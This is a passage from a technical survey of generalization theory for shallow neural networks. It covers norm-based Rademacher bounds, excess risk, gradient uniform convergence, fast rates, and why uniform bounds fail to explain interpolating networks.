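where ‖w_j‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates of w_j. If every input coordinate is at most r in absolute value, the Rademacher complexity is at most 4φr√(ln(2d)/n). This version suits neurons that each use only a few coordinates. With 784 inputs between −1 and 1, the length of an input can reach 28, whereas √(ln(2d)) is only 2.7. But ‖w_j‖₁ can be up to 28 times ‖w_j‖, so for neurons that use all coordinates equally the ordinary path norm gives the smaller bound.

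Many papers limit the two layers separately. Let W be the matrix with rows w_j. Its *Frobenius norm* ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, while its *spectral norm* ‖W‖ is the most it can stretch a unit vector. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Σ_j |a_j| ‖w_j‖ ≤ ‖a‖ ‖W‖_F ≤ √min(m, d) · ‖a‖ ‖W‖.

Bounding the Frobenius norm therefore bounds the path norm at any width, while bounding the spectral norm leaves a factor that can grow like √m.

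Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017) prove a Frobenius-norm bound for deep ReLU networks in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*. Earlier proofs applied contraction once per layer, and each application multiplied the bound by 2. Golowich and colleagues first put the complexity inside an exponential, so these factors end up inside a logarithm and contribute a factor that grows only as the square root of the depth. For one hidden layer, their bound is 2.67 R‖a‖‖W‖_F/√n. The convex-hull argument lowers the constant to 2 and replaces ‖a‖‖W‖_F with the smaller path norm, so the exponential helps only in deeper networks.

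The factor √m for the spectral norm is unavoidable. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2022) prove this for networks with a single output in *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*. If ‖a‖ ≤ b, ‖W‖ ≤ s and the inputs have length at most R, then in sufficiently high dimension ReLU networks of width m can shatter on the order of

(bsR)² m/ε²

points with margin ε, meaning that their outputs lie at least ε above or below a common threshold, as each labelling requires. The number of samples needed for accuracy ε therefore grows in proportion to the width. An earlier lower bound of Golowich and colleagues also contained the factor √m, but it required several outputs and applied only to the Rademacher complexity.

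An m × m matrix with independent random entries ±1/√m shows why the spectral norm is too weak. Its signs largely cancel, so its spectral norm stays bounded as m grows. Two ReLU operations can replace every entry by its absolute value, because |z| = σ(z) + σ(−z). The entries are then identical, so the signs no longer cancel and the spectral norm rises to √m. The Frobenius norm is √m before and after.

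If ‖W‖_F ≤ s, a sample size of order (bsR/ε)², up to logarithmic factors, is enough at any width. Vardi and colleagues prove this for every 1-Lipschitz activation with σ(0) = 0, whereas earlier proofs used the scaling property of ReLU. When d is fixed, their lower bound is the smaller of md and (bsR/ε)√d, up to logarithmic factors. No upper bound matches it, and Vardi and colleagues leave open whether fewer samples suffice in this case.

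The spectral norm does suffice for some restricted networks. In a convolutional layer, all neurons apply the same weights to different patches of the input. If the activation is 1-Lipschitz and no input coordinate belongs to more than q patches, 2q(bsR/ε)² samples are enough to bring the Rademacher complexity below ε. A width-free bound also exists for activations with a rapidly converging power series, but it can be very large. For a smoothed ReLU whose derivative is (1 + erf(z))/2, with b = 1 and sR = 3, it is 1.7 × 10¹¹ samples at ε = 0.1.

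### Measuring from the initial weights

Norm bounds can still depend on width through the norm, which may grow with m. A common theoretical choice of initial weights is |a_j| = 1/√m with random signs and random unit vectors w_j, which gives a path norm of √m. For inputs of length 28 in 784 dimensions, the typical output of this network is about 0.7 at any large width. But the bound 4BR/√n, with n = 60,000, is 4.6 at width 100 and 46 at width 10,000. Because the initial network does not depend on the data, its average output over the sample deviates from its expected value by only about 0.003.

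One remedy is to measure how far the hidden weights move from their initial values W₀. Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018) proved such a bound for ReLU networks in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, replacing ‖W‖_F with ‖W − W₀‖_F and adding a term for the initial layer. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) proved a bound around a nonzero W₀ that does not depend on width or input dimension, but the bound requires a smooth activation.

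Yunwen Lei and Yufeng Xie instead use a path norm of the distance,

κ = Σ_j |a_j| ‖w_j − w_j⁽⁰⁾‖,

in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*. By Cauchy–Schwarz, κ is at most ‖a‖‖W − W₀‖_F. Their result holds for any Lipschitz activation, and a lower bound matches it up to a constant. The difficulty is that σ(w·x) − σ(w⁽⁰⁾·x) doesn't scale with the distance between w and w⁽⁰⁾, so the convex-hull argument no longer applies directly. They cover the possible distances by a finite union of simpler classes, which costs a factor of order √(log m).

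The table gives the bounds for a network with one output and inputs of length at most R. Here h₀ is the root-mean-square length of the vector of hidden outputs at initialization, taken over the sample.

| Source | Activation | Quantity limited | Rademacher complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull and contraction | ReLU | Path norm B | 2BR/√n |
| Golowich and colleagues | ReLU | ‖a‖‖W‖_F | 2.67 R‖a‖‖W‖_F/√n |
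| Vardi and colleagues | 1-Lipschitz, σ(0) = 0 | ‖a‖‖W‖_F | Order R‖a‖‖W‖_F log^(3/2)(n)/√n |
| Neyshabur and colleagues, 2018 | ReLU | ‖a‖ and ‖W − W₀‖_F | Order ‖a‖(R‖W − W₀‖_F + length of W₀x)/√n |
| Lei and Xie | Lipschitz | ‖a‖ and κ | Order (‖a‖h₀ + κR√(log m))/√n |

The bound of Lei and Xie depends only logarithmically on the width if the norms and h₀ stay fixed. But with the initial weights above, ‖a‖ = 1 and h₀ is about √(m/2), so the term ‖a‖h₀/√n is 0.03 at width 100 and 0.29 at width 10,000. These values are far below those from the ordinary path norm, but the term still grows like √m. It stays bounded only if ‖a‖ or the initial hidden weights shrink as the width increases.

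### Choosing between parameters and norms

For classification, the norm bound can be compared directly with the parameter-counting bound. For labels y = ±1, let the training loss be 1 if yf(x) ≤ 0, 0 if yf(x) ≥ 1, and 1 − yf(x) in between. This loss is 1-Lipschitz in f and never smaller than the misclassification indicator. By contraction and the convex-hull argument, the expected excess of the true loss over the training loss is at most 4BR/√n, so 1,600(BR)² samples are enough to bring it down to 0.1. For the ReLU network with 784 inputs and 100 neurons, the parameter-counting bound requires about 4 × 10⁸ samples for the same accuracy. The norm bound requires fewer whenever BR is below about 500, and at BR = 50 it requires 4 million.

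Doubling the width roughly doubles the number of samples the counting bound requires, but doesn't change the number the norm bound requires if B stays the same. The counting bound is better for a narrow network with many samples per weight, or when the weights are unbounded. It also applies to threshold outputs without requiring a margin.

*Nonparametric Regression Using Over-parameterized Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (Yang and Zhou, 2023) shows that least squares over norm-limited networks can learn at the optimal rate, up to logarithmic factors. This holds for any sufficiently large width if the target function has smoothness below (d + 3)/2. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) defines path norms for ReLU networks with biases, skip connections and max pooling.

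A norm bound becomes uninformative if B has to grow quickly with the sample size. For the squared loss, the pair term is of order B²√(d/n), so it goes to zero only if B grows more slowly than (n/d)^(1/4). A Lipschitz loss allows B to grow almost as fast as √n, but even that growth is too slow to fit arbitrary labels. If networks of path norm B can match every assignment of ±1 to the samples, their Rademacher complexity is at least 1. Since it is also at most 2BR/√n, B must be at least √n/(2R), and the bound 4BR/√n is then at least 2. A proof that lets the network interpolate noisy labels therefore can't correctly treat B as a constant.

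Another common error is to train a network, measure its path norm and insert the result as B, although the theorem requires B to be fixed before the data arrive. A union bound fixes this. One can apply the theorem with B = 2, 4, 8, ..., giving the k-th case a failure probability of δ/(k(k + 1)), and then use the first B above the measured norm. This B is at most twice the measured norm if that norm is at least 1. For a path norm of 1,000, k = 10 and the union bound adds only ln 110 ≈ 4.7 to ln(1/δ).

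The repair adds more to the bound when every neuron has its own limits. Neyshabur and colleagues' 2018 proof fixes 2m limits in advance, two for each of the m neurons. Covering all their possible values adds a term of order √(m/n), up to logarithms, where n is the number of samples. Without constants and logarithms, this term is about 0.04 for 100 neurons and 60,000 samples, and it reaches 1 when there are as many neurons as samples.

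## What the bound guarantees about training and test error

Let L(f) be the true risk of a network f and L_n(f) its training error. If Δ is the uniform deviation of the loss over a class of networks, then L(f) ≤ L_n(f) + Δ for every network in the class, including the one that training returns. Δ also limits how much worse the trained network can be than the best network in the class.

### From deviation to excess risk

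Let f̂ be the trained network and f* the network in the class with the smallest true risk. The optimisation error ε_opt is the amount by which L_n(f̂) exceeds the smallest training error in the class. Adding and subtracting training errors gives

L(f̂) − L(f*) = [L(f̂) − L_n(f̂)] + [L_n(f̂) − L_n(f*)] + [L_n(f*) − L(f*)].

The two brackets that compare a true risk with a training error are at most Δ each. The middle bracket is at most ε_opt, because the training error of f* cannot be below the minimum. Therefore

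L(f̂) − L(f*) ≤ 2Δ + ε_opt.

Since f* does not depend on the sample, a bound from Hoeffding's inequality can replace one of the two Δ's when the loss is between 0 and 1. For a threshold neuron in 20 dimensions and n = 10,000, Δ is at most 0.186 with probability 99%. Using two Δ's gives a bound of 0.37, while using one Δ and Hoeffding's inequality for f* gives 0.20 with probability 98%.

One can also bound the deviation of the loss difference between f and the best network f* directly, as Ding and colleagues do. For the squared loss, the terms in y² then cancel. If the true risk grows at least quadratically with the distance from f*, their inequality also bounds the trained network's distance from f*.

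### Any training method, within a fixed class

The derivation does not depend on how training found f̂, so it holds for gradient descent, for minibatch training that revisits each example a thousand times, and for a search by hand. More passes over the data can change L_n(f̂) and ε_opt, but they do not change Δ as long as the weights stay in a class fixed before the data were drawn.

Gradient descent does not generally respect such a limit. One remedy is to project the weights back into the class after each step, and weight decay is another. Suppose training lowers

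L_n(f) + (λ/2) Σ_j (a_j² + ‖w_j‖²),

where the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the initial weights have sum of squares S₀. If the objective never rises above its starting value, the path norm is at most 1/λ + S₀/2 throughout training. This limit is known in advance if λ and S₀ are. For inputs of length at most 1 and a small S₀, λ = 0.1 gives a path norm of about 10, and the norm bound 4BR/√n then needs 160,000 samples to reach 0.1. With λ = 0.01 it needs 16 million.

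*Uniform Convergence of Gradients for Non-Convex Learning and Optimization* (Foster, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2018) uses a similar penalty for single neurons with a smooth activation. With a suitable λ, every stationary point of the penalised training loss has excess risk of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

Certifying a single trained network is much easier if fresh data are available. A test set that played no part in training is independent of the network, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. With 10,000 test examples, the measured error rate is within 0.016 of the true one with probability 99%, whatever the size of the network.

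### Choosing the norm limit after training

The doubling grid from the previous section makes a norm measured after training usable, but rounding up can nearly double the main term.

Suppose n = 60,000, inputs have length at most 1, and the trained network has path norm 4.1. For a 1-Lipschitz loss between 0 and 1, the table shows how much the true loss can exceed the training loss, with probability 99%. As before, the k-th limit on a grid has failure probability 0.01/(k(k + 1)).

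| Choice of limit | B used | 4B/√n | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1, fixed before the data | 4.10 | 0.067 | 0.006 | 0.073 |
| Grid with ratio 2 | 8.00 | 0.131 | 0.008 | 0.138 |
| Grid with ratio 1.1 | 4.18 | 0.068 | 0.009 | 0.077 |

The finer grid needs the 15th limit instead of the third, but k appears in the bound only inside a logarithm under a square root. Choosing the limit afterwards therefore adds 0.004 to the bound here.

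The grid also allows a comparison with networks of every norm. Let pen(f) be the total in the table for a network f, computed from its own norm. With probability 99%, L(f) ≤ L_n(f) + pen(f) for all f at once. If f̂ minimises L_n(f) + pen(f), then for any network f fixed in advance,

L(f̂) ≤ L_n(f) + pen(f) ≤ L(f) + pen(f) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

where the last step can fail with a further probability δ. Vapnik called this method structural risk minimisation. The trained network competes with small and large networks alike, and the comparison with each costs only the penalty for that network's norm.

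### Uniform convergence of gradients

A bound on the loss does not control its slope. Adding 0.01 sin(1000w) to a function of one weight w changes its value by at most 0.01, but changes its derivative by up to 10 and can create hundreds of local minima. Training could stop in any of them, which would make ε_opt large.

*The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses* (Mei, Bai and Montanari, 2016) proves uniform bounds for the gradient and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The bounds apply to smooth losses whose p parameters lie in a ball, with sub-Gaussian gradients and sub-exponential second derivatives. Once the number of training examples n exceeds a constant times p log p, the training gradient is within order √(p log(n)/n) of the true gradient everywhere in the ball, and the Hessian satisfies a bound of the same order.

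Suppose also that, wherever the true gradient is nearly zero, every eigenvalue of the true Hessian is at least η in absolute value. With enough samples, the stationary points of the training loss then match those of the true risk one to one, minima to minima and saddles to saddles. The two points in each pair are at most order (1/η)√(p log(n)/n) apart. For one sigmoid neuron with squared loss and labels that follow the model, Mei and colleagues conclude that the training loss has a single local minimum in the ball, and that gradient descent approaches it at a rate that does not depend on n or d.

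ReLU networks violate the eigenvalue condition, because rescaling w_j against a_j makes the minima form curves, along which the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue.

Foster and colleagues need only the gradients. If Γ is the largest distance between the training gradient and the true gradient over the class, then

‖∇L(w)‖ ≤ ‖∇L_n(w)‖ + Γ.

A nearly stationary point of the training loss is therefore nearly stationary for the true risk, but it could still be a saddle or a poor local minimum. Assuming *gradient domination* rules out both. This condition requires L(w) − L(w*) ≤ μ‖∇L(w)‖^α for some α between 1 and 2, where w* minimises the true risk. Only the true risk has to satisfy it, and the excess risk is then at most μ(‖∇L_n(w)‖ + Γ)^α for any algorithm. For single neurons with a smooth, strictly increasing activation, and for robust regression, about 1/ε² or d/ε samples, whichever is smaller,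 are enough to reach excess risk ε.

For one ReLU neuron, the jump in the derivative makes the gradient bound depend on the dimension d again. Even with inputs and weights in the unit ball, Foster and colleagues find inputs for which the Rademacher complexity of the gradient is at least of order √(d/n) when d ≤ n. They obtain a bound that doesn't depend on d by considering only weights for which few samples lie near the neuron's boundary. If the share of samples within relative distance γ of the boundary is at most √γ, that bound falls like n^(−1/12), so halving it takes 4,096 times as much data. The gradient bound of Tinaz and colleagues for two ReLU neurons depends on d but shrinks to zero at the solution.

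### Following the true loss during training

A gradient bound gives information about every moment of training. Under gradient flow on the training loss, the weights move with velocity −∇L_n(w), so the true risk changes at the rate −∇L(w)·∇L_n(w). Since the two gradients differ by at most Γ,

dL/dt ≤ −‖∇L_n(w)‖ (‖∇L_n(w)‖ − Γ).

The true risk therefore falls for as long as the training gradient is longer than Γ. We can observe the training gradient, so if we had a numerical value for Γ, we could use this inequality to choose a safe time to stop. Training beyond that point may still help, but the bound no longer guarantees that it will.

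It is harder to compare the whole training path with the path that the true loss would produce, because early errors change later gradients. If the training gradient is K-Lipschitz in the weights, the distance between the paths at time t is at most Γ(e^(Kt) − 1)/K. For K = 1 and t = 10, this is about 22,000Γ. *Statistical Inference on Gradient Flows* (2026) shows that the comparison only requires bounding the sampling error along the true-loss path. That path doesn't depend on the data, so the bound only has to hold on a single fixed curve instead of the whole weight space. This Lipschitz argument doesn't cover ReLU networks, because their gradients are discontinuous.

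Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, apply both kinds of uniform bound to a network that averages m neurons,

f(x) = (1/m) Σ_i a_i σ(w_i·x), with ‖w_i‖ = 1.

The inputs are standard Gaussian, and the noisy labels depend on a few directions of x. The sample size is n = αmd with α fixed, so it grows with the network width m. The gradient lemma assumes that σ and its derivative are bounded and Lipschitz. It bounds the gradient errors for all networks whose average |a_i| is at most A. In the units of the training dynamics, the bounds are of order (1 + A)√(log(2m)/m) for hidden weights and (1 + A)/√m for output weights. The proof caps u·x and applies vector contraction, which works because σ' has no jump.

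The lemma guarantees that the training path stays within order m^(−1/4) of the true-loss path up to a time of order (log m)^(1/3), provided the output weights also stay below that order. This time is short because errors can grow exponentially at a rate of order A², where A bounds the size of the output weights. If time and A are both of order T, the exponent is of order T³, and it must stay below a small multiple of log m.

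A bound on the loss alone stays useful for longer during training. Montanari and Urbani show that no output weight exceeds a₀ + a₁t in absolute value at time t, where a₀ and a₁ do not depend on m. This limits the class of networks that training can reach by time t. For bounded activations, the gap between true risk and training error is then at most of order (a₀ + a₁t)²/√m, which is small while t is well below m^(1/4).

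They also use dynamical mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics, to calculate what happens later. The calculation replaces the prediction errors with Gaussian processes that have the same means and covariances. It agrees well with their simulations of real networks, though it is not a rigorous proof. When the output weights start small, the network learns the relevant directions in a time that does not grow with m, and training and test error stay close until t is of order m. The output weights then grow to order √m, the network begins to fit the label noise, and the test error rises. For m = 10,000, m^(1/4) is 10, so the proved period without overfitting is far shorter than the predicted one.

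### When the rate improves towards 1/n

For a threshold neuron that makes no training errors, the bound on the true error falls almost like 1/n instead of 1/√n. This is because, as in Baum and Haussler's rule, a neuron with a true error much larger than 1/n will probably make at least one mistake on the sample. A union bound over the patterns adds the logarithm of their number.

*Localization of VC Classes* (2016) gives an explicit constant by bounding Pg − 3P_n g, where g(x) is 1 if the neuron misclassifies x and 0 otherwise. With a ghost sample average P_n'g,

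P_n'g − 3P_n g = 2(P_n'g − P_n g) − (P_n'g + P_n g).

Random signs and the triangle inequality then give

E sup (Pg − 3P_n g) ≤ (2/n) E max Σ_i (2s_i − 1) g(x_i).

Each error contributes +1 or −3 to the sum, with equal probability. The negative average offsets the fluctuations. In the exponential argument behind Massart's lemma, each error contributes a factor E exp(λ(2s_i − 1)) ≤ exp(2λ² − λ), which equals 1 at λ = 1/2. With at most Π(n) error patterns, the expected maximum is at most 2 ln Π(n), and

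E sup (Pg − 3P_n g) ≤ 4 ln Π(n) / n.

In expectation, the true error is at most three times the training error plus the right-hand side of the bound. If the training error is zero, only the right-hand side remains. *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions* (2013) describes the general trade-off, in which multiplying the training error by (1 + v), for a fixed v > 0, allows a rate of 1/n.

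We get the middle column below by replacing 3 with 1 + c and choosing the best c for the expected training error. All entries bound the expected excess of the true error over the training error for a neuron in 20 dimensions, using the closed form of Sauer's lemma.

| Samples n | Any training error | Expected training error 1% | Training error 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 10,000 | 0.17 | 0.073 | 0.058 |
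| 100,000 | 0.062 | 0.017 | 0.0076 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.022 | 0.0048 | 0.00095 |

At a fixed training error of 1%, the rate eventually returns to 1/√n. This agrees with *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021), which gives the form (V + √(Vk))/n, up to logarithms, for k training errors and VC dimension V. The same paper cites the general lower bound of order √(V/n), so no proof can give the fast rate for all distributions. The class must also be small, because if d ≥ n, a neuron can fit any labels, ln Π(n) can equal n ln 2, and the bound becomes 2.8.

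*Localisation* extends the idea to other losses. *Local Rademacher complexities* (Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson, 2005) measures the complexity only of functions with small variance. This helps when a small excess risk implies that the loss difference from f* has small variance, as it does for bounded regression with squared loss over a convex class. Suppose that functions with variance at most r have complexity about √(rV/n). A first bound r on the excess risk then restricts the supremum to a smaller class, which gives the better bound √(rV/n). Leaving out constants, repeating this step from r = 1 with V/n = 0.002 gives bounds of 0.045, 0.0095, 0.0043 and 0.0029, which converge to the fixed point r = V/n.

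Fast rates also exist for trained ReLU networks, under strong assumptions. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) assume in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* that the network's linear approximation around its initial weights can separate the classes with margin γ. At fixed depth, gradient descent then reaches a risk of order 1/(γ²n), up to logarithmic factors, compared with 1/(γ²√n) in an earlier result for shallow networks. The required width is of order 1/γ⁸, which is 10⁸ at γ = 0.1, before constants.

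### When a condition fails

The bound assumes independent samples, so repeated or nearly identical examples reduce the effective sample size. If 10,000 examples consist of 1,000 independent ones, each appearing ten times, every training error is the same as on the 1,000. The bound for the threshold neuron is then 0.44, and using n = 10,000 gives an unjustified 0.17.

The bound applies to test data drawn from the same distribution as the training sample. If no event is more than K times as likely under a new distribution, the mean of a nonnegative loss is at most K times its old value. If the probability of every event changes by at most v, the mean of a loss between 0 and 1 rises by at most v. Without such a relation between the distributions, the bound does not limit the error under the new one. For example, if an input coordinate is always zero during training, its weights have no effect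 on the training error, but they can determine every prediction once the coordinate varies.

The guarantee depends on the assumed tails. If n independent terms are assumed only to have finite variance v, Chebyshev's inequality bounds the deviation of their average by √(v/(nδ)) at failure probability δ. In 20 dimensions, a union bound over a 1/4-net of 9²⁰ points raises this bound to at least 3.5 × 10⁹ √(v/n). If the label noise has infinite variance, the true squared loss is infinite, so the training error cannot approach a finite mean. Ding and colleagues replace the squared loss with the Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors, and prove sub-Gaussian concentration for deep ReLU networks even when the noise variance is infinite. For quantile regression, they need no moment assumption on the labels.

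The bound can certify a particular network only if its constants are known. A theorem with an unspecified C gives only a rate. The scale κ of the tails must also be known, but no sample can confirm it without further assumptions. A value that occurs with probability 1/(100n) has at least a 99% chance of being absent from n samples, but it can move the true mean by any amount if it is large enough.

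### What remains undecided

The bound can hold even when the class contains no good network. Suppose the inputs have a symmetric density and the label is 1 exactly when x₁x₂ > 0. The label is the same at x and −x, but a threshold neuron without a bias outputs different values at those two points, so every such neuron has true error exactly 1/2. With a million samples in 20 dimensions, the expected uniform deviation is still at most 0.022.

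A good network in the class doesn't help if training doesn't find it. For example, the two-neuron network of Tinaz and colleagues gets stuck during training when both output weights start with the same sign, and ε_opt then stays large regardless of the number of samples.

Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, make both requirements explicit for shallow classifiers with weights between −1 and 1. They assume that some network of width W₀ classifies every example correctly, with outputs at least c from zero. A network of width W can contain about W/W₀ copies of it, which multiplies the outputs by that factor, so the smallest logistic loss is at most about W₀/(cW). If training reaches a loss within a factor q of the smallest, true error ε requires a width of order qW₀/(cε) and, for a fixed activation and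 ignoring logarithms, order (d(W₀ + c)/(cε))² samples. Conversely, for some distributions, any network that minimises the training loss generalises poorly when there are fewer than order W₀ samples.

A network with low true error can also have high error when its inputs are deliberately changed by small amounts. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions and a threshold neuron matches the labels exactly, so its true error is zero. Half of all inputs lie within 0.67 of the neuron's boundary, so its output on these inputs can be flipped by a change of about 2.4% of the typical input length of 28. Applying a uniform bound to the worst loss within a given distance of each input shows only that the robust training error is close to the robust true error. Yu and colleagues prove that both errors can be high. If fitting the data robustly takes a much larger network than fitting only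 the unchanged data, a minimiser of the ordinary training loss can have low robust accuracy.

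## Why the bound does not explain large networks that fit their data

A large network can fit every label in its training set and still predict well on new data. Uniform bounds usually fail to guarantee good predictions from such a network, partly because their constants are loose. They also have limits that no better proof can remove, as two short arguments show.

### Two limits on uniform bounds

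If a class of classifiers can produce every assignment of ±1 labels to the sample, its Rademacher complexity is 1. Symmetrisation then bounds the expected deviation between training and true error rates by 1, which gives no information.

The uniform deviation itself is also large. Draw a second sample of size n, with average P_n'. By the triangle inequality,

sup |P_n g − P_n' g| ≤ sup |P_n g − Pg| + sup |P_n' g − Pg|,

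and both terms on the right have the same expectation. If the class can fit any labels on all 2n points together, some classifier is right on the whole first sample and wrong on the whole second one. The left side is then 1, so the expected uniform deviation is at least 1/2.

The other limit comes from label noise. Suppose noise flips each label with probability p < 1/2, independently of the input. Every classifier then has true error at least p. A network that fits all the noisy training labels has zero training error, so any bound on the gap between true and training error that applies to this network must be at least p. For the squared loss (y − f(x))², without the factor ½, the same argument shows that the bound must be at least the noise variance σ².

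Constants therefore matter much more than usual. If p = 0.2, a bound of 0.2 would prove that no classifier can do better than the network, but a bound twice as large would allow a true error of 0.4. The standard conversion to excess risk, 2Δ, gives at least 0.4 even if the excess risk is zero.

### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard networks on image datasets with random labels. They kept the same hyperparameters, and training took only a small constant factor longer. The table shows two of their networks, trained on CIFAR-10 without weight decay or data augmentation. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour images in ten classes, so guessing gives 10% accuracy.

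| Network | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional), 1.65 million parameters | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| One hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons, 1.21 million parameters | True | 100% | 50.51% |
| One hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons | Random | 99.34% | 10.61% |

On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories. Networks could also fit images of pure Gaussian noise.

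A bound that depends only on the architecture, the inputs and the training method has the same value for true and random labels. For the shallow network, the gap is 0.89 on random labels and 0.49 on true labels, so the bound must be at least 0.89 for both. For the small Inception network, the gap is 0.90 on random labels and 0.14 on true labels.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a shallow ReLU network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n distinct points. All n neurons share one weight vector w and differ only in their biases, and w is chosen so that the projections z_i = w·x_i are distinct. The points are numbered in order of increasing z_i, and neuron j has a threshold b_j between z_(j−1) and z_j. Its output on point i is max(0, z_i − b_j), which is zero for all points before the j-th. The matrix of outputs is triangular with a positive diagonal, so some choice of output weights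 fits the labels exactly. For 50,000 images with 2,352 inputs each, this takes 102,352 parameters, less than a tenth of the number in the 512-neuron network.

The 512-neuron network can do the same for two classes. Baum's slab construction needs four ReLU neurons per slab, so 512 neurons make 128 slabs, which together pick out any 301,056 points in general position. This is far more than 2n = 100,000, so without a limit on the weights, the expected uniform deviation for this architecture is at least 1/2 at the size of CIFAR-10, if the inputs have a density.

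*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) uses the random-label experiment to argue against the idea that training confines a network to a simple class. If it did, networks trained on random labels would have high training error. However, the experiment does not rule out bounds that use the trained weights. Fitting random labels may require larger weights than fitting true ones, and a bound based on the norm of the weights would then distinguish the two cases. Training on true labels could still produce only a small class of networks.

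### Shrinking the class to what training produces

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, consider the smallest class that still covers the algorithm's output. They allow the bound to ignore a fraction δ of all possible datasets, and include only the classifiers that the algorithm produces from the rest. They then construct a problem in which the uniform deviation over this class is close to 1, although every classifier in it has a tiny true error.

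Each input in the linear example has two parts, x = (u, v). The short part u carries the label y, with u = 2yq for a fixed vector q of norm 1/√n. The long part v is Gaussian noise in D dimensions, with variance 32/D per coordinate and D much larger than n. One pass of gradient descent from zero gives the weights 2nq for u and Σ_i y_i v_i for v.

On a new input, the first part contributes y·4 to the output, and the noise part contributes a random amount with standard deviation about 32√(n/D). If D = 1,000n, the standard deviation is about 1.0, so the classifier misclassifies roughly 0.004% of new inputs.

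On a training input, the noise part contributes another 32y, because the weights contain y_i v_i and ‖v_i‖² is about 32, so the output is about 36y. If we replace v_i by −v_i, the output becomes about (4 − 32)y = −28y, which has the wrong sign. The classifier therefore misclassifies every point in the dataset S' obtained from its training set S by reversing the noise.

Since S' has the same distribution as S, a bound cannot discard all such datasets. Each of S and S' lies in the retained collection with probability at least 1 − δ, so both do with probability at least 1 − 2δ. If δ ≤ 1/4, then for some retained S, S' is also retained and the classifier trained on S misclassifies all of it. The class contains this classifier, and the bound must also hold when S' is the sample, so the bound must be at least 1 minus the classifier's true error.

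The norm bound fails in the same way. The weight vector has length about 6√n, the inputs have length about 5.7 and the margin is about 36. For a loss that falls from 1 to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to 36, symmetrisation bounds the expected gap by about 1.9. This bound does not depend on n, so more data do not improve it as long as D grows in proportion to n.

### A wide ReLU network on two spheres

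Nagarajan and Kolter repeat the argument experimentally for a shallow ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons. The inputs are uniform on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and each input is labelled by the sphere it lies on. They train the network by stochastic gradient descent, in batches of 64, until it classifies 99% of the examples with a margin of at least 10.

As the number of training examples n grows from 4,096 to 65,536, the test error falls roughly like 1/√n. Moving every training point radially to the other sphere and reversing its label produces a bad dataset, which has the same distribution as the training set but which the network misclassifies completely. The network's decision boundary bends around individual training points and stays between the spheres almost everywhere else.

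This experiment is stronger evidence about real training than the linear example, because the inputs have no separate noise coordinates and n exceeds the input dimension. But it covers only one task, and the network's behaviour was measured rather than proved. Nagarajan and Kolter also exclude explicit regularisation, such as weight decay, from their claim.

They measured norm bounds on deeper networks, with five layers of width 1,024, trained on MNIST one example at a time. As the number n of training examples increased, the distance from the initial weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the layers' spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n. Two published bounds based on these quantities grew at least as fast as n^0.68, while the test error fell like n^(−0.43). With ten times as much data, the bounds therefore increased by a factor of at least about 4.8, while the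 error fell by a factor of about 2.7.

Larger batches gave better behaviour, so the exponents depend on batch size. A shallow network has only two layers of weights, and its norm bound 4BR/√n grows with n only if the path norm B grows faster than √n. Parameter-counting bounds fall like 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, but they start from a much larger value.

### Two-sided and one-sided bounds

The classifiers in these counterexamples have low true error and high error on another dataset. Guaranteeing a trained network's true error requires only a bound in the opposite direction, on how far true error exceeds training error. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, point out that a small one-sided bound then always exists. If one keeps only the datasets on which the algorithm produces a classifier with true error at most ε, the one-sided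 deviation over those classifiers is also at most ε.

This bound is circular, because choosing the datasets already requires knowing that the algorithm works. Standard proofs don't take advantage of needing only a one-sided bound. Random signs are symmetric, so symmetrisation without absolute values bounds the deviation in each direction by the same quantity. Nagarajan and Kolter also show that in their examples PAC-Bayes bounds, which are usually one-sided, are at least as large as the two-sided deviation.

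### Bounding a nearby predictor

Deleting the noise weights fixes the problem in the linear example. This leaves a classifier g that uses only the label-carrying coordinates. g makes no errors, and a class with so few weights has a small uniform deviation. On new inputs, the trained classifier rarely disagrees with g.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, turn this into a general method. For a trained network f̂ and any surrogate g,

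L(f̂) − L_n(f̂) = [L(f̂) − L(g)] + [L(g) − L_n(g)] + [L_n(g) − L_n(f̂)].

Uniform convergence has to control only the middle bracket, and the other two need separate arguments. In the linear example, the argument is that a new noise vector is nearly perpendicular to the learned noise weights. Nagarajan and Kolter had already considered the classifier without noise weights, and objected that a bound for that classifier does not fully explain why the original classifier works.

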